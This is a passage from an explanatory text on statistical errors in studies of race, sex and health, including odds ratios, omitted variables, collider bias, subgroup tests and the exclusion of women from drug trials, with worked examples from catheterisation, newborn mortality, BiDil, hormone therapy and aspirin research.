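The doctors referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients. By coincidence, the rates for men and women were also 90.6% and 84.7%. The paper summarised each gap as an odds ratio of 0.6, and newspapers turned this into "40% less likely". But odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

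- White patients: 90.6 / 9.4 ≈ 9.6
- Black patients: 84.7 / 15.3 ≈ 5.5
- Odds ratio: 5.5 / 9.6 ≈ 0.6
- Ratio of probabilities: 84.7 / 90.6 ≈ 0.93, or 7% less likely

For a rare event, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal. If the referral rates had been 1% and 0.6%, "40% less likely" would have been right. When nearly everyone is referred, a small difference in the referral rate produces a large difference in the odds.

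Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch pointed this out in the same journal five months later. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarises their critique, which included a second problem. Each type of patient had 180 doctors, and the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Patient in the film | Referred | Rate |
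|---|---|---|
| White man | 163 of 180 | 91% |
| Black man | 163 of 180 | 91% |
| White woman | 163 of 180 | 91% |
| Black woman | 142 of 180 | 79% |

The Dartmouth summary gives a rate of 78% for Black women. Averaging this with the rate for Black men produces the 84.7% for Black patients, and averaging it with the rate for White women produces the 84.7% for women. A single gap thus appeared as two general findings, one about race and one about sex. The original paper included the breakdown, with odds ratios of 1.0 for Black men and White women and 0.4 for Black women, but its abstract led with the pooled results.

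The gap for Black women remains after the correction. Doctors declined to refer 38 Black women, compared with 17 patients in each of the other groups. But only two actresses played all the Black women, so the doctors may have reacted to something particular about either performer. The result held when Schulman and colleagues adjusted for how the doctors rated each patient's personality, but ratings on a few scales cannot capture everything about a performance. The evidence that Black women differed from what separate effects of race and sex would predict was also borderline (P = 0.06). Schwartz and her colleagues also noted that nobody had shown catheterisation was the best care for every patient in the films.

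The misreading spread quickly, and California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* describes White House meetings and talk of congressional hearings after the first reports. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had given the correct rates, 91% and 85%, on publication day, in a story that California Healthline summarised, and had noted that Black women accounted for most of the difference. In July the researchers conceded that the odds ratios had probably confused people, and the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the overstatement. According to PR News' *Media needs better clarification of controversial medical research*, even the US Surgeon General had confused odds with probability, and the clarification got far less coverage than the study. Penn LDI's *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs Controversy* credits the study with putting health disparities on the public agenda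 shortly before Congress funded a landmark report on them, *Unequal Treatment*.

### Newborn deaths and the doctor's race

Schulman and colleagues could assign patients to doctors at random, but Brad Greenwood and three colleagues had to use observational data when they asked in 2020 whether Black newborns survive more often in the care of Black doctors. They used records of 1.8 million Florida hospital births from 1992 to 2015 and identified doctors' race from online photographs. About 0.3% of White babies died in hospital, whatever the doctor's race. Among Black babies, 0.9% died in the care of White doctors and 0.4% in the care of Black doctors.

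The babies might have differed in health, so the researchers adjusted for insurance, date, hospital and the 65 most common diagnoses among newborns. In a model with these controls, the extra mortality of Black babies was 58% smaller under Black doctors. This result is the source of the widely repeated claim that a Black doctor halves the gap. The strictest model also compared Black and White babies treated by the same doctor, and in it the extra mortality was 39% smaller under Black doctors.

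The list of 65 diagnoses used as controls left out the most important one, very low birth weight (under 1,500 grams). Babies this small are rare, and most of them survive, but they die far more often than heavier babies. *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality* (Borjas and VerBruggen, 2024) cites national figures for 2007 in which the 3.3% of Black newborns who were this small accounted for 81% of Black newborn deaths. The hospital coding system splits very low birth weight into 30 codes. Each was too rare to make the list, because diagnoses were chosen by how often they occur instead of by how strongly they affect death.

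This mattered because the smallest Black babies usually had White doctors. Among Black babies, 3.4% of those with White doctors had very low birth weight, compared with 1.4% of those with Black doctors. One plausible reason is that such babies go to specialised intensive care units, where Black doctors may be scarcer. Birth weight was a confounder because it was linked to both the doctor's race and the baby's chance of dying.

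Borjas and VerBruggen reran the analysis on the same Florida data, replacing the 65 diagnoses with a single yes-or-no entry for very low birth weight. The table shows how many fewer Black babies per 100,000 died with a Black doctor, after allowing for any difference in death rates among the same doctors' White patients. Without controls, the figure was 486.

| Other controls | With the 65 common diagnoses | With very low birth weight instead |
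|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 350 | 121 |
| Insurance, date and hospital | 250 | 64 |
| All of these, changes within each hospital over time, and the individual doctor | 136 | 33 |

The last two numbers in the right-hand column are too small to distinguish from zero. The formula for omitted-variable bias shows why the estimate fell so far:

bias ≈ γ × (ρ_B − ρ_W)

Here γ is the increase in the risk of death associated with very low birth weight, about 18 percentage points. The two ρ terms are the differences between Black and White babies in the share with very low birth weight, 0.2 percentage points among Black doctors' patients and 2.3 points among White doctors' patients. The bias is therefore about 0.18 × (0.002 − 0.023) = −0.0038, or 380 deaths per 100,000. That is more than three quarters of the original 486.

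Greenwood and his colleagues had warned that an omitted variable might remain. They also ran a standard diagnostic to estimate how strongly unmeasured factors would have to influence the result, relative to the measured ones, to remove it. Once the model included hospitals, the unmeasured factors would have needed about one and a half times as much influence, which is usually reassuring. But the 65 diagnoses were a poor basis for that comparison. When Borjas and VerBruggen dropped them all, the estimate in the strictest model fell only from 136 to 131.

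The reanalysis does not rule out an effect of the doctor's race. When the strictest model controls for very low birth weight, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 109 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 43 more, so a modest benefit remains possible. The new control is hard to object to, because a doctor who takes over after birth cannot change the baby's birth weight. Borjas and VerBruggen could repeat the work so closely only because the original team gave them its file on doctors' race.

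#### How far the claim spread

The University of Minnesota, where one of the researchers worked, said in 2020 that an effect of this size would prevent about 1,400 deaths a year nationally. That number fits the model that doesn't control for individual doctors. The strictest original model would give about 720. The reanalysis would give about 190, and its margin of error easily includes zero.

In a dissent from the June 2023 US Supreme Court decision that ended race-conscious university admissions, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that for high-risk Black newborns a Black physician "more than doubles the likelihood that the baby will live". Heritage Foundation's *Justice Jackson's Trifecta of Wrong on "Research" on Racial Preferences*, from a conservative think tank, traces the sentence to a brief by the Association of American Medical Colleges. The study could not support the claim, because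 about 99.1% of Black babies with White doctors survived and that rate could not have doubled. The raw death rate was less than half as high with Black doctors, and someone seems to have applied that ratio to survival, much as reporters had confused odds with probability in 1999. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ted Frank on Justice Jackson's Dubious Claim about Infant Mortality*, a critic of the dissent puts the improvement in survival at 0.13% to 0.2%. Other misdescriptions of the study appeared in medical journals. Brown-Madan, Williams and Langston (2023), in *Correction*, revised their account of it in a paper about bias in a newborn intensive care unit.

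The medical colleges later clarified their statement, but Turley (2023), in *Justice Jackson Accused of Second False Claim in Affirmative Action Dissent*, found the original version still appearing in the press. The dissent gave the claim a much larger audience.

Replies to the reanalysis mostly concerned why nobody had caught the problem earlier. Medical Brief's *Study debunks theory of black babies' risks with white doctors* describes a commentary by the economist Theodore Joyce, who suggested that very low birth weight was hard to extract from the data. He also noted that the original paper appeared soon after the murder of George Floyd, which may have affected how reviewers read it. Medical Brief also reports that the original researchers said readers were wrong to take their study as a reason to match newborns and doctors by race. The original paper had almost 700 citations by then,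 and the reanalysis, published only a month earlier, had one.

Evidence about newborn deaths is also of little help in judging the other effects of sharing a doctor's race. In a 2018 study in Oakland, Black men who saw a Black doctor were more likely to raise health concerns and accept invasive screening. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard*, from October 2024, calls the evidence for better outcomes particularly strong. *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance*, a review from June 2026, finds the most consistent evidence for communication, trust and satisfaction, and warns against reading all the findings as causal. The review's more cautious assessment fits the evidence better, since patients often choose their doctors and much of the research is observational.

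### A heart drug tested in one race

Randomisation would have dealt with the birth-weight problem, but a randomised trial can still omit the comparison needed to support a claim. BiDil combines two older drugs that relax blood vessels, hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate, in one pill. In the 1980s, American researchers tested the combination against a placebo in a trial of 642 men with heart failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve BiDil in 1997 because the evidence was too weak. In 1999, researchers reanalysed the old records by race, and the combination appeared to help Black men and do little for White men.

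Only about 180 of the 642 men were Black, and the trial had divided them among three treatments. Showing that a treatment's effect differs between two subgroups requires a direct test of the difference. A clear benefit in one and an unclear benefit in the other is not enough. NitroMed, the company that owned BiDil, sponsored a new trial, but it enrolled only people who identified as Black.

Anne Taylor and colleagues published the results in 2004. The 1,050 patients had moderate or severe heart failure and kept taking their usual drugs. In the placebo group, 54 of 532 died (10.2%), compared with 32 of 518 on BiDil (6.2%), or about one fewer death for every 25 people treated. The trial was stopped early because the difference was so large. Early stopping tends to exaggerate benefits somewhat, but this was good evidence that the drug helped patients like those in the trial. In June 2005 the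 FDA approved BiDil for heart failure in self-identified Black patients, its first approval of a drug for a single racial group.

Many people took the approval as proof that Black and White hearts respond differently. To show that, researchers would have to estimate two benefits and subtract one from the other:

difference in response = (placebo deaths − BiDil deaths) among Black patients − (placebo deaths − BiDil deaths) among other patients

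The trial found that BiDil reduced mortality among Black patients by 4.0 percentage points, but it had no data on White patients. If BiDil also saved 4 in 100 White patients, the difference between the groups would be zero. If it saved none, the difference would be 4 points. The trial's results would have been the same in either case. A trial without data on other patients can't show whether a drug works in Black patients because they are Black.

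FDA officials Robert Temple and Norman Stockbridge defended the decision in 2007. They pointed to the older trials, which suggested a weaker effect in White patients, and argued that the agency should not withhold an effective drug from Black patients while waiting for studies in other groups. Their argument is a sound reason to approve the drug for Black patients, but a weak reason to believe that its effect differs by race. Regulators had long approved drugs for everyone after trials in mostly White patients. NitroMed also had a commercial reason to seek a race-specific approval, because its patent on using the drug in Black patients lasted until 2020, thirteen years longer than its general patent.

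BiDil sold poorly, and NitroMed stopped marketing it in 2008. American guidelines still recommend the combination most strongly for Black patients who have symptoms despite standard treatment. The label could do harm because doctors are less likely to offer the drug to white patients who might benefit, and researchers have less incentive to look for the trait that actually predicts a response.

### The birth-weight paradox

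Adjusting for birth weight removed an error from the Florida analysis, but it creates one in studies of smoking during pregnancy. Babies of smokers are smaller and die more often than other babies. But in 1971 Jacob Yerushalmy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers survived more often than those of nonsmokers. He took this as a reason to doubt that smoking harmed babies.

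Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán found the same pattern in about three million American births from 1991. Babies of smokers had a death rate 55% higher than other babies, yet among those with low birth weight their death rate was 21% lower. In 2006 the three researchers explained the paradox with a causal diagram. A simple version has one unrecorded cause, a serious birth defect:

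```
smoking ───→ low birth weight ←─── birth defect
   │                                    │
   └────────────→  death  ←─────────────┘
```

Low birth weight is a collider because both maternal smoking and birth defects can cause it. If a small baby's mother did not smoke, a defect is a more likely explanation, and defects are far more dangerous than being small. An analyst who looks only at small babies is therefore comparing smokers' babies with nonsmokers' babies, a larger share of whom are very sick.

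The invented numbers below show the effect. One baby in 100 has a defect, whether or not the mother smokes. Smoking doubles the risk of death among babies without a defect, and size by itself does not affect the risk.

| | Died, mother did not smoke | Died, mother smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with a defect | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Small, without a defect | 4 of 400 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
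| All small babies | 54 of 500 (10.8%) | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) |
| Normal weight | 95 of 9,500 (1%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| All babies | 149 of 10,000 (1.5%) | 248 of 10,000 (2.5%) |

Smoking doesn't help anyone in this table. It lowers the average death rate among small babies only because it adds 500 babies without defects to that group. Someone who saw the third row but had no information about defects would conclude that smoking protects small babies.

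A similar pattern misled comparisons by race. For decades, small Black babies in the United States survived more often than White babies of the same weight, although Black babies as a whole died about twice as often. This could happen if whatever made more Black babies small was usually less deadly than a birth defect, because small White babies would then include a larger share of very sick ones. Comparing babies of equal birth weight also hides part of the inequality, because poor health and hardship in pregnancy lead to infant death partly through low birth weight. In the Florida records, Borjas and VerBruggen found nearly identical death rates for Black and White babies of the same weight, so the advantage is not a fixed trait of Black babies.

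Collider bias may not fully explain the apparent advantage of smokers' babies, because researchers disagree about whether the unrecorded causes are common and deadly enough to produce it. The epidemiologist Allen Wilcox proposes another explanation, that each population has its own normal range of birth weights. A 2,400-gram baby is further below average in a population with heavier babies, so the same weight can indicate a more serious problem there. When he compared babies by their position within their own group, the apparent advantage disappeared. Under either explanation, comparing babies of the same low birth weight is the wrong way to measure the harm of smoking.

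The Florida comparison of doctors by race is different because a baby's birth weight is determined before the doctor treats it. Adjusting for birth weight therefore does not hide any of the doctor's effect. An unrecorded birth defect could still distort the comparison if it influenced which doctor a baby got, but leaving out birth weight would not solve that problem.

### The slavery hypothesis of high blood pressure

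High blood pressure is more common among Black Americans than among White Americans. In 1991, Thomas Wilson and Clarence Grim proposed a historical explanation. They argued that salt had been scarce in parts of West Africa, and that many captives on slave ships then died of diarrhoea, vomiting and sweating, which drain the body of salt. In their account, people whose bodies retained salt survived more often and passed the trait to their descendants. That trait would raise blood pressure on a modern salty diet.

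The explanation is correct only if every step is true, though each sounds plausible. Philip Curtin, a historian of the slave trade, replied in 1992 that the records did not support the historical claims. West Africans got salt from the coast and through long-distance trade, and he found no good evidence that salt loss was the main cause of death at sea. The central step cannot be tested directly, because nobody can now compare the bodies of those who died with the bodies of those who lived.

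The selection would also have had to be extremely strong. About 14% of the people forced onto slave ships died before arrival. If half of them had a fully inherited salt-saving trait, and 10% of those with it died compared with 20% of the rest, then 45 of every 85 survivors would have the trait, or 53% instead of 50%. Two more rounds of equally severe selection, one on the march to the coast and one in the first years of slavery, would raise the share to 59%. If the trait doubled a person's risk of high blood pressure, the rise from 50% to 59% would increase the average risk by about 6%.

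The difference between Black and White Americans is many times larger. In 2005 the epidemiologist Richard Cooper and colleagues compared surveys from several countries and found high blood pressure in 44% of Black Americans and 27% of White Americans. The rate was about 14% in Nigeria and 55% in Germany. The Nigerian rate fits the hypothesis, since Nigerians' ancestors had not crossed the Atlantic, but the German rate does not. An earlier study by Cooper's group found rates of 16% in West Africa, 26% in the Caribbean and 33% among Black Americans. Black people in the Caribbean also descend from survivors of the slave ships, so the voyage cannot explain why they had less high blood pressure than Black Americans. Body weight and salt intake also rose from West Africa to the Caribbean to the United States.

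None of this rules out genes that affect how individuals handle salt, and some studies find that blood pressure responds more strongly to salt in Black Americans on average. Even if that difference holds up, it would not show that slave ships produced it. The story still entered textbooks and popular television, and in 2018 two physiologists, Heidi Lujan and Stephen DiCarlo, were still urging colleagues to stop teaching it. A student who learns it may attribute a patient's high blood pressure to events in the seventeenth century and overlook the patient's diet, weight, stress and access to treatment.

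### Signs and checks

| Error | Telltale sign | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread statistic (catheterisation) | A headline gives a ratio without the underlying rates | Write out the rate for every group, including combinations such as Black women |
| Omitted variable (newborn deaths) | The controls do not include the strongest known cause of the outcome | List the main causes of the outcome first, then compare how common they are in each group |
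| Missing comparison group (BiDil) | A study of one group supports a claim about a difference between groups | Enrol both groups and test whether the effect differs |
| Selection on a common effect (birth weight) | A known hazard looks protective among selected patients | Draw the diagram and repeat the comparison in everyone, without adjusting for anything the hazard can change |
| Untested mechanism (slavery hypothesis) | A story accounts for a gap, but its steps have no evidence of their own | Test each step, and look for a population in which the story predicts something different |

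## Which errors recur in studies of women's health and sex differences?

Many of the errors in studies of race also occur in studies of women's health. In the case of hormone therapy, researchers could see how far wrong the observational studies had been because a large randomised trial tested the same treatment. Hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen that a woman's ovaries stop making at menopause. Women who still have a uterus also take progesterone or a synthetic version of it (a progestin), because estrogen alone can cause uterine cancer.

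### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors first prescribed hormones for symptoms such as hot flashes. Observational studies then suggested that the hormones also protected the heart. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, American hormone prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

The Nurses' Health Study was among the most influential of these studies. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 American nurses for up to 20 years after menopause. Adjusted for age alone, the rate of heart attacks and coronary deaths was 46% lower among women taking hormones than among women who had never taken them. Hormone users were leaner and smoked less, and adjusting for this and other risk factors reduced the difference to 39%. Adjusting for diet, exercise,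 vitamins and aspirin as well reduced it to 36%. Because these further adjustments changed the estimate so little, confounding seemed a minor problem.

The Women's Health Initiative, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested the idea by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill of estrogen and progestin or to a placebo. The results appeared in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002).

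| Estrogen plus progestin compared with no hormones | Coronary heart disease |
|---|---|
| Nurses' Health Study | 36% lower |
| Observational studies pooled in 1998 | 34% lower |
| Women's Health Initiative trial | 29% higher |
| The same trial, first year only | 78% higher |

The harm was small in absolute terms. Each year, 37 of every 10,000 women on hormones developed coronary disease, compared with 30 on placebo. There were also eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and eight more invasive breast cancers per 10,000 women a year, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. Death rates were the same. The trial's safety board stopped it after an average of 5.2 years, mainly because the breast cancer results had crossed a limit set in advance. A parallel trial of estrogen alone, in women without a uterus, ended in 2004 and also found no overall benefit for the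 heart.

#### Healthier users and social class

In the observational studies, women or their doctors had chosen whether they took hormones. Marcia Stefanick, a researcher on the trial, says in *Makary, RFK Jr. Exaggerate Chronic Disease Benefits of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2025) that women who took hormones were less obese, more active, better educated and less likely to smoke than other women. Hulley, Grady and colleagues had warned in 1998 that such differences might account for the apparent benefit.

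Social class affects both access to hormone therapy and the risk of heart disease, so it is a confounder. A 2002 review by Linda Humphrey and colleagues found no protection against heart disease in the studies that had adjusted for socioeconomic status. An earlier study, of women in Walnut Creek, California, had found that estrogen users were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide and homicide. Estrogen is unlikely to prevent homicide, so users must have differed from other women in ways the researchers had not accounted for.

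But hormone users' better health cannot be the whole explanation. If the nurses who took hormones were simply healthier, they should have had fewer strokes too. Instead, nurses on estrogen plus progestin had 45% more strokes than those who had never used hormones, close to the 41% increase in the trial. The observational study agreed with the trial on strokes but not on heart disease, which points to an additional error specific to the heart.

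#### Time since starting treatment

In the trial, the extra risk of heart disease was greatest in the first year. An earlier trial in women who already had heart disease found a similar pattern. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, women taking hormones in the earlier trial had a 52% higher risk in the first year and a 33% lower risk in years four and five, with no difference overall.

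A study that begins with women already taking hormones misses the harm that occurs soon after they start. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 women have fragile arteries. Without hormones, 10% of these women have a heart attack each year. Hormones raise this to 50% in the first year and have no effect afterwards. The other 9,800 women have about 20 heart attacks a year with or without hormones. Each woman is counted at most once.

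| Heart attacks | 10,000 women who start hormones | 10,000 women who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 + 20 = 120 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Year 2 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| Both years | 150 | 78 |

In this example, hormones cause many heart attacks and prevent none. A researcher who enrolled both groups at the start of year 2 would still find about 20% fewer heart attacks among users, because many of the most vulnerable users had already had one and were excluded. This is selection on a collider, since hormones and fragile arteries both affect who reaches year 2 without a heart attack.

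The nurses' questionnaires added to the problem because they came every two years, and Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by her answer at the start of the period. If a nurse started hormones three months after returning the form and had a heart attack five months later, they counted the heart attack among women not taking hormones. They acknowledged that they could say little about the first months of use.

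#### Analysing the nurses' data as a trial

*Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) recommends treating an observational analysis as an attempt to copy a particular randomised trial, called the target trial. The researcher first writes down that trial's protocol: who is eligible, which treatments are compared, when follow-up starts, what counts as an outcome and how the analysis will be done. The researcher then finds people in the records who fit each part of the protocol, and adjusts for the recorded confounders.

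Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) had already applied this approach to the nurses in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*. They divided the study into a sequence of small "trials". At the start of each one, they took the women who would have been eligible for a real trial and separated those who then started estrogen plus progestin from those who did not. They followed both groups from that point and kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped the hormones, as the main analysis of a randomised trial does. A nurse could be a non-starter in one trial and a starter in a later one.

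The new analysis found a 42% higher risk of heart disease among women who started treatment in the first two years, and a 4% lower risk over the whole follow-up (95% confidence interval from 22% lower to 18% higher). The large benefit had disappeared, although the data came from the same study. Hernán and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining difference from the trial could come from the nurses' longer follow-up and how soon after menopause they started treatment.

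This suggests that, among the nurses, the timing of the comparison mattered more than unrecorded differences in social class. They all had the same occupation, so class may have mattered more in other studies. *Point*, an article that defends the study of existing users, notes that researchers also reconciled the two kinds of evidence by separating women according to how long they had taken hormones. A new analysis can therefore include existing users if it accounts for when they started.

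The reanalysis is limited because it was done after the trial's results were known and because emulating a trial does not correct for unrecorded confounders. Many later studies did not solve the problem. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled research published from 2000 to 2019 and still found 21% fewer heart attacks among hormone users in the observational studies.

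#### The dispute over boxed warnings

After the trial, the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on estrogen products. On 10 November 2025, the health department, HHS, announced that the FDA would remove the warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box. The FDA would keep the uterine cancer warning on estrogen-only products that act throughout the body. New labels would advise starting such products before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

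There was a good case for changing the boxed warning. The women in the trial were 63 on average, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, and the trial was designed to test disease prevention, not relief of symptoms. The warning also covered vaginal estrogen, which carries little if any of the risk. JoAnn Manson, who worked on both the nurses' study and the trial, said in OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) that the box "scares everyone away" and that removing it might draw attention to how the findings differ by age.

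Officials went further and promoted hormones to prevent disease. HHS said women may reduce their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. *Makary, RFK Jr. Exaggerate Chronic Disease Benefits of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* traces the cardiovascular figure to a 1991 review of estrogen-only treatment, which had called for a randomised trial to confirm it. Citing that figure without the trials that followed repeats the mistake of treating an association as causal. The Alzheimer's figure comes from a 1996 study of a single Californian retirement community. Three much larger studies, each with at least 60,000 participants, have since found a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease among users. These associations may not be causal either, and four trials in women soon after menopause found no effect on cognition.

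A better argument that estrogen protects the heart is the "timing hypothesis", which holds that it protects healthy arteries but can harm diseased ones. In a 2015 pooled analysis of trials, women who started hormone therapy within ten years of menopause had 48% less heart disease. Excluding one Danish trial of about 1,000 women, which had no placebo, made the difference statistically insignificant. In the Women's Health Initiative, younger women on estrogen alone had fewer heart attacks after 13 years, but those on estrogen plus progestin did not. The hypothesis could be right, but no trial large enough to settle the question has confirmed it.

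HHS also described the trial's increase in breast cancer as statistically non-significant. That was true of the first report, in which the confidence interval ran from no increase to a 59% increase. The full analysis in 2003 found a significant 24% increase, which persisted over 20 years of follow-up. Estrogen given alone lowered the risk.

In *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (2025), the trial's investigators took no position on the boxed warning but repeated that women should not take hormone pills to prevent chronic disease. In February 2026, former members of the trial's safety board called for a proper advisory panel. That month the FDA approved the first six revised labels. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the agency approved new labels for three estradiol patches on 30 October, again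 without an advisory committee. Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information. There is less disagreement about treating symptoms. Ungar (2026), in *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, describes a growing consensus that women should not simply have to endure them.

### Aspirin and stroke

The timing hypothesis depends on a difference between subgroups, and such differences are easy to find by accident. In 1978, the Canadian Cooperative Study Group reported a trial of aspirin and another drug in 585 patients who had recently had warning signs of a stroke. Aspirin reduced strokes and deaths by 31% overall and by 48% among men, but showed no significant benefit among women. In 1980, the FDA approved aspirin for preventing strokes in men only, and did not extend approval to women until 1998.

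Fewer than a third of the patients were women, so the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit in them. The invented trial below is about the same size.

| | Stroke or death with aspirin | Stroke or death without aspirin | Reduction | Standard error | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 200 (15.0%) | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 10.0 points | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| Women | 15 of 90 (16.7%) | 17 of 90 (18.9%) | 2.2 points | 5.7 | 0.70 |

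The standard error measures how much a result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. P is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if aspirin had no effect. The two P values seem to show that aspirin works in men and not in women. But as with BiDil, a claim about a difference between groups needs a direct test of that difference, called a test for interaction:

z = (10.0 − 2.2) / √(4.0² + 5.7²) = 7.8 / 7.0 ≈ 1.1

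A value of z at least this far from zero would occur about 26% of the time if aspirin worked equally well in both sexes. The invented trial therefore provides almost no evidence of a sex difference. It also doesn't show that aspirin works in women. Without other information, the best estimate for women is probably close to the overall result.

Later trials supported that reading. In 2009 the Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration pooled 16 trials with about 17,000 patients who already had vascular disease. Aspirin reduced serious vascular events by about a fifth, and the reduction was similar in men and women. A 2005 trial in nearly 40,000 healthy women found fewer strokes with aspirin but no fewer heart attacks. Earlier research in healthy men had found the opposite, so some doctors came to believe that aspirin prevented strokes mainly in women.

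#### Multiple comparisons

The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. If a treatment works equally well in everyone and they run k independent tests, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

When there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 5% for one test and 46% for 12 independent tests. ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, demonstrated the problem in 1988 by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall but appeared slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra.

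The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a result has to reach P < 0.004. The Women's Health Initiative used this correction for seven outcomes, along with another for repeated looks at the data during the trial. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on strokes ran from a 7% to an 85% increase before correction, and from a 14% decrease to a 131% increase after it. Other trials have since confirmed that hormone pills raise the risk of stroke, so the correction made a real harm look doubtful. Such corrections reduce false alarms but lead researchers to miss some true effects.

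They also don't remove confounding. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, counted 2,007 associations in summaries of papers from the Nurses' Health Study, 1,165 of them statistically significant. Chance alone would have produced about 100. Some of the others must be real effects, and researchers tend to put significant results in their summaries. But a study this large can also produce very low P values for small differences between healthier and less healthy women.

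### How often claimed sex differences hold up

Nikolaos Patsopoulos, Athina Tatsioni and John Ioannidis (2007) examined 432 claims that a gene affects men and women differently, in 77 papers whose titles reported such a difference. Only 55 claims (12.7%) had adequate support from a test for interaction. The papers contained enough data to repeat the analysis for 188 claims, and fewer than half of these reached P < 0.05. Other researchers had consistently replicated only one of the 60 claims that seemed best supported.

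Genetic studies of that period were often small, so studies of treatments are a fairer test. Joshua Wallach and colleagues (2016) looked at 109 comparisons of men and women in systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence from trials. Eight (7%) showed a statistically significant sex difference, and chance alone would produce about five. In four cases the first trial on a topic had found a significant difference, but it was no longer significant when the reviewers added later trials. None of the eight differences had changed treatment recommendations in recent guidelines.

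These surveys show that a newly reported sex difference is usually a poor basis for treating men and women differently. They do not show that men and women respond alike, because most trials are too small to tell. Suppose that half the patients in a trial are women and the overall effect has a standard error of s. Each sex supplies half the data, so the effect within each has a standard error of √2 × s. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of

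√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s

Researchers need four times as many patients to detect a sex difference in a treatment's effect as to detect the overall effect, if the two are the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large. *Innovative design and modelling to improve sex and gender analysis*, a 2025 paper, recommends publishing results for each sex, with confidence intervals, even when a trial finds no difference, so that others can pool them.

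Few researchers analyse or report results by sex. *Reporting of sex and gender in randomized controlled trials in Canada* found subgroup analyses by sex or gender in six of 100 trials. *Lack of sex-related analysis and reporting in Cochrane Reviews* examined 516 reviews from 2018 and found that 142 gave main outcomes or subgroup results by sex. Patsopoulos and Wallach could study only published comparisons, which probably favoured striking differences.

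### Women missing from drug trials

For some drugs, no one collected data on women. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, regulators became wary of exposing fetuses to untested drugs. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to exclude "women of childbearing potential" from the earliest trials, except for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The exclusion applied to nearly every woman before menopause, including those who used contraception or had no male partner.

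Under the policy, many women still took part in the later, larger trials that test whether a drug works. But companies choose doses largely from the early trials, so a drug could reach those larger trials at a dose based mainly on men. Some large prevention trials also enrolled only men, such as the Physicians' Health Study, which tested aspirin in 22,071 doctors. In 1993 the FDA withdrew the restriction, and Congress required federally funded researchers to include women in clinical trials. Older drugs stayed on the market at their existing doses.

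A model trained on such evidence can perform well on average but badly for women. Suppose that the best dose of a drug is 10 mg for men and 7 mg for women, and that a model without information on sex or body size learns from 900 men and 100 women. It will recommend the average, 9.7 mg, for everyone. Men will get 3% too little and women 39% too much. The average error across the same mix of patients will be only 0.54 mg, even though the error for women is 2.7 mg.

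Adding women to the data may not help if the label is wrong. A hospital's records may contain as many women as men, but if its doctors prescribed the standard dose, a model trained on their prescriptions will learn to predict that dose for everyone. To find a better dose for women, developers need records of what happened to women on different doses, and preferably a trial.

Equipment can also create a difference in outcomes between women and men. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) cites a study in which women with an implanted heart pump had more strokes than men with one. Manufacturers did not introduce a smaller pump for women until 2010, almost 50 years after doctors first used the device. If poor fit caused some of the strokes, a model trained on the older records would treat female sex as a risk factor and overstate the danger for women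 with the smaller pump.

### The sleeping pill dose for women

Zolpidem, a sleeping pill sold as Ambien, went on sale in the United States in 1992 with a usual dose of 10 mg for both sexes. In January 2013 the FDA halved the recommended starting dose for women to 5 mg and advised doctors to consider 5 mg for men as well. The agency worried about people driving to work with the drug still in their blood. It associated blood levels above 50 nanograms per millilitre with impaired driving, and in studies of about 250 women and 250 men, 15% of the women and 3% of the men were above that level eight hours after a 10 mg dose.

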